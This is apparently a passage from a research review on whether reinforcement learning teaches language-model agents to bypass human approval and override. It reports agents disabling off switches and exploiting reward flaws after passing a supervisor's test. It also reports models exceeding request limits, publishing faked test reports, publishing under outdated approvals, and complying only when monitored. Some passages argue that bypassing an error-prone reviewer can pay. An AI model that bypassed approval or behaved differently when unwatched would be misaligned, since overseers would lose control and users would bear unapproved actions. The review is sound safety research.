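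In the second half, participants who saw only their own results chose the improved option 44% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw both results. Missing information does not fully explain these low rates, because participants who saw both results made the better choice 64% of the time in the second half when the risky option got worse instead of better. People were slow to return to an option that had started badly, even when they could see it improving. Those who gave more weight to recent results adapted better.

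Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found evidence against the hot stove effect in two experiments with options that changed over time. The typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, although the effect predicts this. Lock-in can therefore happen under certain learning rules, but it is not a general law of learning from experience. Whether it happens to an agent depends on how much the agent explores and what its training rewards.

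### Credit for a late answer

When a result arrives late, the learner has to work out which earlier action caused it, a problem called credit assignment. Herrnstein's pigeons could get this wrong, because a bird that switched keys and found food on the first peck was rewarded for switching as well as for pecking. To prevent this, Herrnstein withheld food for 1.5 seconds after each switch. In sessions without this delay, two birds made only 50% and 56% of their pecks on the key that supplied about 66% of the food.

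An agent could make a similar mistake while waiting for approval. Suppose it sends a request, checks the status five times and then receives an approval that would have come without the checks. If the payment succeeds, GRPO gives the checks as much credit as the request, so the agent may learn to check more often than it needs to.

Other methods learn one step at a time. The simplest, temporal-difference methods, update each step's estimated value using the estimate for the next step, so credit for a successful payment moves back only one step per attempt.

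Suppose all estimates start at 0, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and one waiting step separates the request from an approved payment worth 1. The first attempt raises the waiting step's estimate to 0.5 but leaves the request's at 0, and the second raises the request's to 0.25. With ten waiting steps, the request's estimate stays at 0 until the eleventh attempt. An immediate bypass that earns 1 reaches 0.5 after a single attempt. Even with γ = 1, an agent that rarely explores could therefore settle on bypassing before learning that a slow reviewer always approves.

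GRPO avoids this lag by crediting the whole attempt at once, but it can penalize actions that did no harm. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts. In four it asks for approval and the request times out, and in the other four it bypasses approval and succeeds. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantage is −0.5 for each attempt that asks and +0.5 for each that bypasses. If the agent checks the account balance in all eight attempts, the positive and negative advantages for that check cancel out. But if it checks the balance only in the four attempts where it also asks, each check gets an advantage of −0.5. Training then discourages a useful precaution along with the request because the two occurred together.

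### From one reviewer to others

A neural network uses the same weights to choose actions in every situation, so an update after one manager's denial can also change how the agent acts with other managers. A learner with a separate estimate for each manager could stop asking one for approval and still ask another.

How widely the agent learns to bypass approval depends partly on what it can see. If the input names the reviewer, and training includes both a fast manager who usually approves and a slow one who usually refuses, a small penalty for bypassing can teach the agent to ask the first and bypass the second. If every reviewer in training is slow and unhelpful, the reward does not train the agent to treat a better one differently.

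People also generalize avoidance beyond the case where they learned it. In the experiments reported in *Transitions from avoidance*, participants first learned to group stimuli into two categories, then to avoid a stimulus from one category and approach one from the other. Rewarding a competing behavior reduced generalized avoidance in new contexts.

A learner that ignores an important difference may never discover it. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes simulations and an experiment in which paying attention to only some of the options' features produced a bias like the hot stove effect. An agent might similarly learn to skip any step marked "approval required", whoever the reviewer is. It would then never receive the prompt approvals that could teach it to tell reviewers apart. Experiments that train language models on some tasks and test them on others give more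 direct evidence of how far learned violations spread.

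## Formal models and toy experiments with human override

Since 2016, researchers have used small mathematical models and simulated worlds to study agents that a human can stop or overrule. Most of this work concerns off switches, but it is also relevant to approval steps, because in both cases an agent may learn to avoid human control that reduces its reward. Whether it does depends partly on the learning algorithm and partly on how the training data record the human's actions.

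### When an overseer replaces the agent's action

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) model action modification, in which an overseer replaces an agent's chosen action with another. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations (states), the actions, the probability of each next state, the rewards and the discount factor. They add a rule, P_A(a | π, s), for the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π.

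Without an overseer, P_A matches the policy. If an overseer blocks all payments, P_A gives payment a probability of zero, however often the agent tries to pay. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers an overseer who first tests how the agent behaves elsewhere.

The common learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, but they can lead to different policies when an overseer replaces the agent's actions.

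Evolution strategies vary a policy at random and keep the changes that earn more total reward. If the overseer's replacement of the agent's actions lowers that total, evolution strategies favor policies that avoid it. The agent may steer toward states where the overseer has less control, or change whatever behavior triggers the replacement.

Q-learning estimates a value Q for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action that took place toward

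r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If an overseer replaces a payment with doing nothing, the bad result lowers the estimate for doing nothing and leaves the estimate for paying unchanged. The maximum also assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action in the next state, even if an overseer would block it. Q-learning therefore ignores the overseer.

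Sarsa, a related method, replaces Q-learning's maximum over next actions with the value of one particular next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions, which differ in how that action is chosen. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the agent's own policy, so it ignores the overseer, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken, after any replacement. An agent trained with Empirical Sarsa learns that overseen states lead to less reward and avoids them, but once in such a state it still chooses as if nobody will interfere.

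Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without an overseer. The proof requires every action to keep occurring in every state. An overseer who always blocks an action breaks this condition, so the agent never observes what the action would have earned.

### An overseer who tests the agent first

Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms in a small task. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In either place, it can complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw, while in reality it gets 2 and 3, respectively.

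When the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, which lasted 10 million steps each. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of ending up in the other place.

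| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed the task honestly in both places would average 1.8. Q-learning does far worse because its estimates leave out the supervisor. It assigns a value of 3 to exploiting the flaw in reality, so its estimate for choosing reality is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but the supervisor aborts nearly every attempt.

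Empirical Sarsa learns that acting in reality usually ends in an abort, so it retreats to the simulation. Evolution strategies find the highest-reward policy, which behaves well in the supervisor's test and then, in reality, exploits a flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their repeated attempts reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

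### Interruptions and off switches

The result for Q-learning extends *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the human never meant to discourage it from going out.

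Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the policy that would be best without further interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. They fix Sarsa by updating its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the human forced, which is the idea behind virtual Sarsa. The interruptions must also allow some exploration, so their probability can rise toward 1 only gradually.

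Their proof for Sarsa uses an example in which the better choice depends on how often a human interrupts. An agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in a safe state, or 1 per step by also visiting a second state, where a human may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying in the safe state is worth 1.8, and using both states is worth 2 if the human never interrupts. If the human interrupts half the time, using both is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that accounts for interruptions avoids the second state.

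*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a similar problem in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being frozen until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable this interruption by stepping on a button, but reaching it makes the route longer.

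A2C, a policy-gradient method from the same broad family as GRPO, learned to use the button, but Rainbow, a neural-network relative of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on a change Leike and colleagues made to their code so that it learned from the action that took place. When the interruption forced the agent to go up instead of left, Rainbow learned from "up".

Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with a slightly altered grid. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. However, individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between the two strategies during training.

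The same algorithms were also tested in a gridworld with a bottle of whisky on the agent's route. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignored the random moves, just as they had ignored the interruptions. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. An algorithm that doesn't resist human interruptions may therefore also fail to protect itself from damage.

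Such differences depend on how an algorithm treats the replaced action. Leike and colleagues had attributed them to whether an algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another. That explanation fits Q-learning, which is off-policy, and Sarsa, which is on-policy, but it doesn't fit virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

These results leave it uncertain how GRPO would respond to having its actions replaced. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether developers could easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, a simple forerunner of GRPO, in an extra experiment where the overseer favored actions the policy was unlikely to choose. REINFORCE earned −0.54 on average, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa, and 0.55 for evolution strategies.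 They left a precise account of its behavior to future work.

### Why a denial affects learning differently

Asking for approval is an action that nobody replaces. The reviewer's answer arrives as part of the next state, so algorithms that ignore replaced actions still learn from denials.

Suppose a payment is worth 1 and a manager allows 30% of payments. In one version, the agent tries to pay, and the manager silently replaces the other 70% with doing nothing. Q-learning records each blocked payment as "did nothing, earned 0". The estimated value of paying stays at 1, so the denials give the agent no incentive to look for another route.

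In the other version, the agent can ask first or pay without asking. This is the earlier comparison between asking and bypassing, with no penalty and no delay. When the manager refuses, Q-learning receives a reward of 0 for asking. Its estimate for asking settles around 0.3, while its estimate for paying without asking is 1, so it learns to bypass approval. Evolution strategies and both forms of Sarsa learn the same behavior. Any method that finds the action with the highest average reward will do so too, if it tries both options often enough.

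Langlois and Everitt make a point about the whisky that supports this reasoning. A designer could record the move the agent proposed instead of the random move that replaced it. The stumbling would then count as a state transition, part of how the world responds to the agent's action, and both Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would learn to walk around the bottle.

They add that a designer can make this change only if the intervention depends on the policy's choice in the current state. A manager who answers the current request meets that condition, but the supervisor in the simulation task does not, because it intervenes based on what the agent would do in another state.

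An experiment in *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) comes close to testing this point. A Q-learning agent earned 10 points for each step in a blue cell and lost 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a red button, which moved the agent away from the blue cell. The agent could go to the button and disable it.

When the human used the button during training, the agent learned to disable it before going to the blue cell. It scored 9,945 points in a 1,000-step trial, close to the maximum of 9,967. When the human began pressing the button only after training, the agent never disabled it, although 50 presses cut its score to 5,655. Q-learning had ignored interruptions in the other gridworlds, but here it learned to prevent them. This fits the distinction above if the forced moves appeared to the learner as changes in the world that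 reduced its reward.

Riedl and Harrison kept an agent from learning to disable its override button by connecting the agent to a simulation whenever the human pressed the button. The agent kept earning simulated reward while the human moved its real body. In a simpler version, the agent regained control of its body as soon as the human released the button. That agent still learned to disable the button in one layout.

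Hiding an intervention in this way would work poorly for an approval channel, because an agent that doesn't know about a denial cannot stop and report. During language model training, a refused tool call also stays in the record as the model wrote it, so the update can make that call more or less likely depending on what followed.

### Deferring to a reviewer who makes mistakes

An agent could also have a reason to ask for approval that task reward leaves out, because the reviewer may know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

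The robot's incentive to let the human decide is

Δ = E[π_H(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π_H(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The first term is the value of asking. The second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better.

Suppose the agent believes that a payment has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance of costing the user 10. Paying without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A manager who always judges correctly would approve only the good payments, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and Δ is 8 − 6 = 2.

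Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The incentive generally grows with the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain of U, asking is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake.

Now suppose the manager refuses every bad payment but also refuses a fraction f of the good ones. Asking is then worth 8(1 − f), which falls below 6 once f exceeds 0.25. If the manager refuses 70% of good payments, asking is worth only 2.4. An agent that cares only about the user's interests would bypass this manager. In general, asking is better only when the harm the reviewer prevents exceeds the benefit lost to mistaken refusals.

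If the manager is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad payments, asking is better only if the manager is right more than 80% of the time, because the agent is already 80% confident that the payment is good. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the agent should ask exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the agent's own first guess.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error more realistically, with the human making more mistakes when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

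An agent has no reason to ask a reviewer whose answers don't depend on the merits of the action. If the manager approves 30% of payments at random, asking is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, compared with 6 for paying at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that asking such a human is never worth more than the better of acting without asking and switching off. A timeout that happens because the manager is busy has the same effect, since it carries no information about the payment.

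The game has no waiting time, but a discount factor is easy to add. If γ = 0.98 and the perfect manager takes 15 steps to answer, asking is worth 0.98^15 × 8 ≈ 5.91, slightly less than paying at once. Delay can therefore cancel the benefit of the manager's good judgment, even for an agent with good aims.

An agent trained on task reward resembles the robot that is certain of U. It gets the same reward for a finished payment with or without permission, so a denial gives it no information that could raise its score.

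The off-switch game also treats the human's answer as evidence about what is best. But a manager may be entitled to refuse even a good payment, and an agent that defers only when it expects the manager to be right does not respect that entitlement.

### Later versions of the off-switch game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the model so that chance first decides what the action is worth. It describes the design problem as avoiding both an agent that has little incentive to ask, because it is too sure of the user's wishes and considers the user unreliable, and one so unsure that it asks too often to be of much use.

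In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses a learned model to estimate the human's values from it. The robot then acts, does nothing or defers to the human. If the human can make mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's values. But this uncertainty may not be enough. The agent in the payment example was unsure whether the payment was good, but it still did better by bypassing a manager who refused too many good payments.

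Even a reviewer who reasons well may lack information. Garber and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the two sides have different information, and Overman and Bayati summarize the result as private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, an agent may have read an invoice that the manager has not. If the manager refuses the payment because it looks unsupported, the agent can conclude that the manager would have approved it after seeing the invoice. Sending the invoice with the request would remove this reason to bypass approval.

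### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game extends the off-switch problem to many steps and lets both the agent and the human learn. At each step, an existing policy proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to take it or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

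An unanswered request counts as permission. This removes the problem of timeouts, because an agent that asks an inattentive human incurs only the penalty for asking.

The main theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single function, the potential, tracks both sides' incentives. Whenever one side alone changes its policy, its own value changes by exactly as much as the potential. The human's value can then be written as

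human's value = potential + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

The second assumption, the ask-burden assumption, is that this extra term does not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting. Under these assumptions, if the agent benefits from acting instead of asking in some state, the switch cannot make the human worse off. This is because the agent's gain equals the rise in the potential, and the human receives the same rise plus a change in the extra term that is zero or positive.

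Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as requirements for the designer to meet. The simplest way to meet them is to give the human and the agent the same reward, which makes the theorem almost automatic. If the two rewards differ by private amounts of up to κ per step, the human may lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40, so small differences can make the guarantee very weak over long tasks.

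The appendix covers a case close to an ordinary denial, in which an overseeing human always shuts the agent down. Shutdown earns the agent nothing, so it never benefits from asking about an action it values. If the human oversees with probability q and the action is worth V to the agent, acting earns q × V more than asking. With q = 0.7 and V = 1, the agent gains 0.7 by not asking.

The ask-burden assumption holds in this case if the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. If a payment instead earns the agent 1 but costs the user 10, the agent still gains 0.7 by not asking, while the user loses 7 on average, apart from the effort saved by not answering. The theorem does not cover this payment, although an approval step should catch payments like it.

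Another theorem limits how much oversight can reduce task performance, but it assumes that the human replaces a risky action with a safe one that is nearly as good. If the human shuts the agent down instead, the limit holds only if shutting down was close to the best option. A reviewer who often refuses useful actions does not meet that condition.

### Experiments with the Oversight Game

In the lava gridworld mentioned earlier, both sides at first intervened in about half of the steps. By the end of training, the rate had fallen to 28%, and the agent no longer entered the lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and picked a random safe move, but the agent could continue toward the goal afterward.

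Overman and Bayati also tried a penalty of 0.05 each time the agent asked and 0.5 each time the human oversaw. The agent then asked in about 40% of steps, while the human oversaw only about 32%. The higher penalty made the human more selective, but the agent kept asking and still avoided the lava.

For a more realistic test, they used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for agents with tools. In one, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when access should end. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, turned each scenario into a short sequence of safe and risky states. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both the agent and the human, with separate trained add-ons for the two roles. At each state, it gave its choice as a single word.

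Asking deducted 3 points and overseeing deducted another 3. Going ahead without oversight at a risky state usually had a 70% to 95% chance of a penalty between 18 and 50 points. If the agent asked and the human oversaw, this penalty did not apply. In the smart-lock scenario, Overman and Bayati calculate an average return of about +21 for asking only at the two risky states, −32 for never asking and −18 for always asking.

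The agent trained on 114 scenarios in ten separate runs, and the other 30 scenarios were used for testing. By the end, the agent asked in at least 97.9% of risky states in every run, up from about 85% at the start. In safe states, it asked 40% to 50% of the time at the start and an average of 3.9% by the end, although one run ended at 19.3%.

The runs show that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to ask selectively when the reward favors doing so. The instructions helped by telling the agent to ask about ambiguous or risky actions, which may explain why it already asked so often at the start. The simulated human also learned to oversee nearly every risky state, so it seldom ignored the agent.

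The experiment provides little evidence about frequent denials, because stopping a task still earned between 3 and 9 points. The training update also credited each choice with the reward from that step alone. In the smart-lock scenario, if oversight halted the task at the first risky state, the agent gained 6 points for the halt and lost 6 for asking and overseeing, for a total of 0. If the task continued, that step scored −6, and the reward for finishing came later. A halt therefore earned more credit than an approval, whereas it would usually earn less if the reward depended only on the task.

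### The missing test of denial rate and delay

None of these toy experiments varied how often a reviewer refuses or how long they take to answer while keeping everything else the same. Leike and colleagues fixed the interruption rate at 50%. Riedl and Harrison compared only two conditions, training with and without button presses. Orseau and Armstrong's example has a threshold that depends on the interruption rate, but the example is a calculation, not an experiment. The best-known studies of human override do not contain such a test, though other work may.

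A calculation suggests how the interruption rate might affect an agent's incentive to disable the off switch in the off-switch gridworld. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and pressing the button that disables the switch adds 4. An agent that reaches the goal directly gets 50 − 10 = 40, and an interrupted agent gets −100. With interruption probability θ, the direct route has an expected return of 40 − 140θ, while using the button gives 36. Without discounting, disabling the switch gives the higher expected return once θ exceeds about 3%. The threshold is low because an interruption reduces the return by 140 points and the detour reduces it by only 4.

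An experimenter could test approval steps directly in an equally small world where the agent chooses between asking for approval and bypassing the step. Some training runs would vary the approval rate, and others would vary how many time steps the agent has to wait. The break-even formula predicts when bypassing becomes the better choice. The runs would show whether agents switch at that point, or stop asking earlier because a few early denials kept them from learning the value of asking.

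## Reinforcement learning experiments with language-model agents

Shen ran the closest test of the learning argument in a language model, training the small open model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks where breaking a stated limit earned more reward than respecting it. Other researchers have trained models to follow a company policy, to admit that a problem has no answer, or to ask users better questions. None of these experiments varied how often a reviewer refuses requests or how long the reviewer takes to answer, so each tests only part of the argument.

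### Tasks where breaking a limit pays

In one of Shen's tasks, the agent has a list of computing jobs. It can run a job locally or send requests to an external service, and it earns more reward for finishing more valuable work. The instructions limit the total number of requests, but nothing stops the agent from making more. The environment records every request, so those made from other accounts still count toward the limit.

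Shen used a task only if it met two conditions:

- The agent can finish the basic task within the limit. Shen confirmed this by carrying out such a run with the agent's own tools.
- At least one run that breaks the limit earns more than every run that respects it. Shen calculated the most that a compliant run could earn, or an upper bound on it, and then carried out a violating run that earned more.

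The first condition ensures that the agent can complete the task without a violation. The second ensures that the agent earns more task reward by breaking the limit.

Shen trained one model with GRPO on task reward alone, and another on the same reward minus 1 for any run that broke a limit. Both models' instructions stated the limits. A violation counted as profitable if the run earned more than the best compliant run could have.

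The test used 24 request-budget tasks, each in two versions, one with a tight allowance and one with a generous allowance. The work and the scoring were the same in both. Each model attempted each version twice, for 48 attempts per allowance.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, tight allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
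| Any violation, tight allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished with no violation, tight allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of work done, tight allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Share of work done, generous allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models reached the required minimum in every attempt, so the violations produced work beyond that minimum. A developer who looked only at output would see it rise from 0.675 to 0.908 and might not notice that much of the gain came from requests the agent had no permission to make.

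The model trained with the penalty still used the external service. In one pair of attempts, it made 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the generous one, staying within the limit both times. It broke the tight limit in 4 of 48 attempts, but never gained from doing so.

On nine request-budget tasks, the original model committed no violations in 36 attempts. After training on task reward, 32 of 36 attempts at the same tasks included a profitable violation. Choosing tasks on which the original model had no violations slightly exaggerates the difference, but chance is very unlikely to explain a change this large.

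In another task, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report, and its reward depends on the report. The agent can raise its score by publishing an old passing report or changing the tests. Profitable violations rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48. As the score rose, the repairs got worse. Even with broader permissions, the share of repairs that worked fell from 0.926 to 0.208.

Each comparison uses one trained model per condition, so the 48 attempts measure how that model behaves, but not how much the result would vary if Shen repeated the training.

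### Conflicts in a quarter of the training tasks

Real training data would rarely consist entirely of tasks where violations are profitable. Shen therefore trained two models on the same 64 tasks and varied how many had a tight limit. Profitable violations on the request-budget tasks reached 18.8% when a quarter of the tasks had a tight limit and 81.3% when all of them did.

Limiting conflicts to 25% of tasks delayed the habit but did not prevent it. Shen continued this training until the model had received 128 updates based on 2,048 attempts, about 512 of which involved a conflict. By then, 97.9% of attempts at the request-budget tasks contained a profitable violation, as did 83.3% of attempts at a task about dividing resources between periods.

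A likely reason is that the other tasks had generous allowances, so the agent could make many requests and was rewarded for doing so. Training therefore reinforced heavy use in every kind of task, and the reward gave the agent no reason to check whether it had permission. If approval steps work the same way, an agent could learn to bypass them even when reviewers refuse only a minority of its requests.

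### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the best compliant run earns V_c and the best violating run earns V_s. A penalty of λ for any violation cuts the second to V_s − λ, so compliance is the better choice when

λ > V_s − V_c

In a billing task, the best compliant run earned 0.87, and Shen found a violating run that earned 0.91. The penalty for violations must exceed 0.04 to make that run score lower than the best compliant one, and Shen used a penalty of 1.

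Shen's check also caught every violation, because it read the environment's full record. If it had caught only one in ten, the penalty would have had to exceed 0.4 to deter the same run.

Even when a penalty is large enough to make compliance the best choice, a model may still not learn to comply. Shen continued training a model that had already learned to violate limits. It broke the limit in 44 of 48 request-budget attempts after further training with task reward alone, and in 34 of 48 after further training with the penalty. The model trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in 4 of 48 attempts, although the two experiments used different test sets and amounts of training.

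GRPO's comparison within groups may explain part of this. If every attempt in a group breaks the limit, the penalty lowers all the returns equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. The penalty discourages violations only when at least one attempt in the group complies, which becomes rare once the agent usually breaks the limit.

### Approvals that go out of date

Shen also tested the models on workflows they had not seen in training. In one, the agent processes sensor data, patches a program and publishes it. Publication requires a current test report and a current approval, but the program's owner can change the requirements while the agent works. The tools let the agent publish even when these documents are outdated.

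In one pair of runs, both trained models finished the work correctly and had an approval, A1. The owner then changed the testing rule and replaced the terms of A1, without altering the program. The model trained on task reward alone published under A1. The model trained with the penalty ran the test again, obtained a new approval, A2, and then published. The reward-only model's mistake resembles the loan payoff in *Bank-World*, where the agent had an approval that did not cover what it did.

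On 32 further tasks with changing requirements, the original model finished without a violation in 67% of attempts, compared with 53% after training on task reward and 89% after training with the penalty. All three models did all of the work in every attempt, so a grader that checked only the published program could not have distinguished between them.

The fall from 67% to 53% could be chance, since each figure comes from 64 attempts. Shen found larger falls after rewriting the workflow for other settings. In financial settlement, the original model finished safely in 27 of 48 attempts, and the model trained on task reward did so in 16. Warehouse and manufacturing versions showed similar falls, but in a public-services version safe completions rose slightly, from 13 to 16.

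The violations on the 32 tasks also rarely increased the reward. The model trained on task reward committed a violation in 30 of 64 attempts, but only 6 of those runs received more reward than the best possible compliant run. The model may have learned to ignore limits on tasks where doing so increased its reward, and carried the habit over to the others. Some of this behavior predates the training, since the original model failed to finish safely in a third of its attempts.

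The penalty helped less in more complicated workflows. In one, the owner withdrew permission to use an outside vendor and later granted it again on different terms. Safe completions rose only from 29 of 64 with task reward alone to 36 with the penalty, and the original model had 27. In another, the approval message introduced new requirements. The model trained on task reward finished safely in 27.1% of attempts, compared with 62.5% for the model trained with the penalty.

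These experiments show that training can make an agent less likely to stay within its permissions when doing so reduces its reward. They don't show how an agent responds to a reviewer who often refuses or fails to answer. In the request-budget tasks, the instructions stated the agent's allowance, so it did not have to ask for one. In the publishing tasks, the agent did need approvals, but Shen did not vary how often or how quickly it received them.

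The share of training tasks with a tight limit is the nearest equivalent to a denial rate, and a larger share produced more violations for the same amount of training. But the limit was stated in advance, so the agent never experienced asking and being turned down. The experiments therefore cannot show whether early denials would make an agent stop asking even when asking is worthwhile.

### Compliance that depends on being monitored

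Shen applied the penalty to every training run and did not test whether the model would still comply if it believed nobody was checking. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training Natural Schemers*, using Kimi K2.6, an open model. They rewarded the model for following company policies that made it less helpful to users, much as an approval step can block something a user wants.

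The agent could open a file that showed whether a reviewer was monitoring the session. According to the policy document, the company might take the agent out of service if a review found that it had departed from the policy. A reviewer monitored every training session. After training, the researchers tested the agent in pairs of sessions that differed only in whether the file reported monitoring. They subtracted the compliance rate in unmonitored sessions from the rate in monitored ones.

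| Task | Company policy | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sell every customer the expensive plan | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Code commits | Skip the type check for users on the free tier | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Sensitive questions | Send biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model | 0.18 | 0.43 |

The figures after training are averages over four runs. A gap of 0.95 means the agent almost always followed the sales policy when monitored and almost never followed it when unmonitored.

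All training sessions were monitored, so an agent that complied only when monitored would have earned the same reward as one that always complied. The outcome therefore depended on the model's existing reasons for complying.

The model learned those reasons in earlier training, when Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave it 11,298 synthetic documents and 718 example sessions. These taught it to maximize the total help it gives people, treat rules as means to an end, judge risks by the evidence and understand how monitoring works. None of the material showed a model behaving differently when watched. But in one sales session before reinforcement learning, the model weighed the harm of overcharging a nonprofit against the help that future visitors would lose if the company withdrew the model.

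A control model without most of this preparation went through the same reinforcement learning and developed no gap in two of the tasks. In the sales task, two of its four runs showed gaps of 0.39 and 0.31, apparently because the habit of complying had not yet spread to unmonitored sessions. The researchers conclude that the effect came from the preparation, not from reinforcement learning alone. But the control also had far less training overall, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the preparation's content from the effect of its amount.

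The main figures were measured when monitored compliance stopped improving. With further training on the sensitive-question task, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance fell to zero or nearly zero in three of the four runs, as the agent began to comply in unmonitored sessions too. The gap mostly persisted on the sales task. The full procedure also produced a large gap on the sales task in Qwen3.8-27B, but training did not increase the gap in the larger Qwen3.5-397B. The method did not work on Nvidia's Nemotron models.

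The experiment suggests that penalizing an agent for bypassing approval steps has limits. If every training run is checked, an agent that accepts a denial only because a bypass would be noticed earns the same reward as one that would accept it anyway. To tell them apart, developers would need to test the agent in situations where it has reason to think nobody would notice a bypass.

### Giving up and asking questions after training

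Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied whether models admit that they don't know the answer to a math problem, which is comparable to an agent stopping after a denial. They trained four small models on solvable problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They tested the models on problems that lacked the information needed to solve them.

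Training could cut the rate at which models replied "I don't know" to unanswerable problems by more than 80%. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave that reply to only 1% of one set of unanswerable word problems. The rate was 81% when the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to them. Two of the other models improved about as much, but the smallest reached only 4%. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, though it fell by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems.

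This is the clearest evidence that rewarding only finished answers can train a model not to stop. But the models had no reviewer or tools. Also, a model that guesses at an impossible problem gets it wrong, while a model that pays without approval may complete the payment correctly.

Studies of whether agents ask users questions have found a smaller effect. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the relevant functions in a codebase from vague requests. The model could ask a simulated user questions. Training on task success alone raised its task score from 38.6 to 56.8. Its score for considerate interaction barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.5, and its interaction score on a separate research task rose from 37.6 to 39.6.

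The agent gets credit on that score when the session takes little effort from the user, and loses credit if it answers a vague request wrongly without asking. The score doesn't count questions. As the agent became more accurate, it would have lost less credit for failing to ask, so the score could have stayed steady even if the agent asked less often. When Sun and colleagues also rewarded easy questions and respect for the user's preferences, the score on the coding task rose to 75.6, and task performance improved about as much as before.

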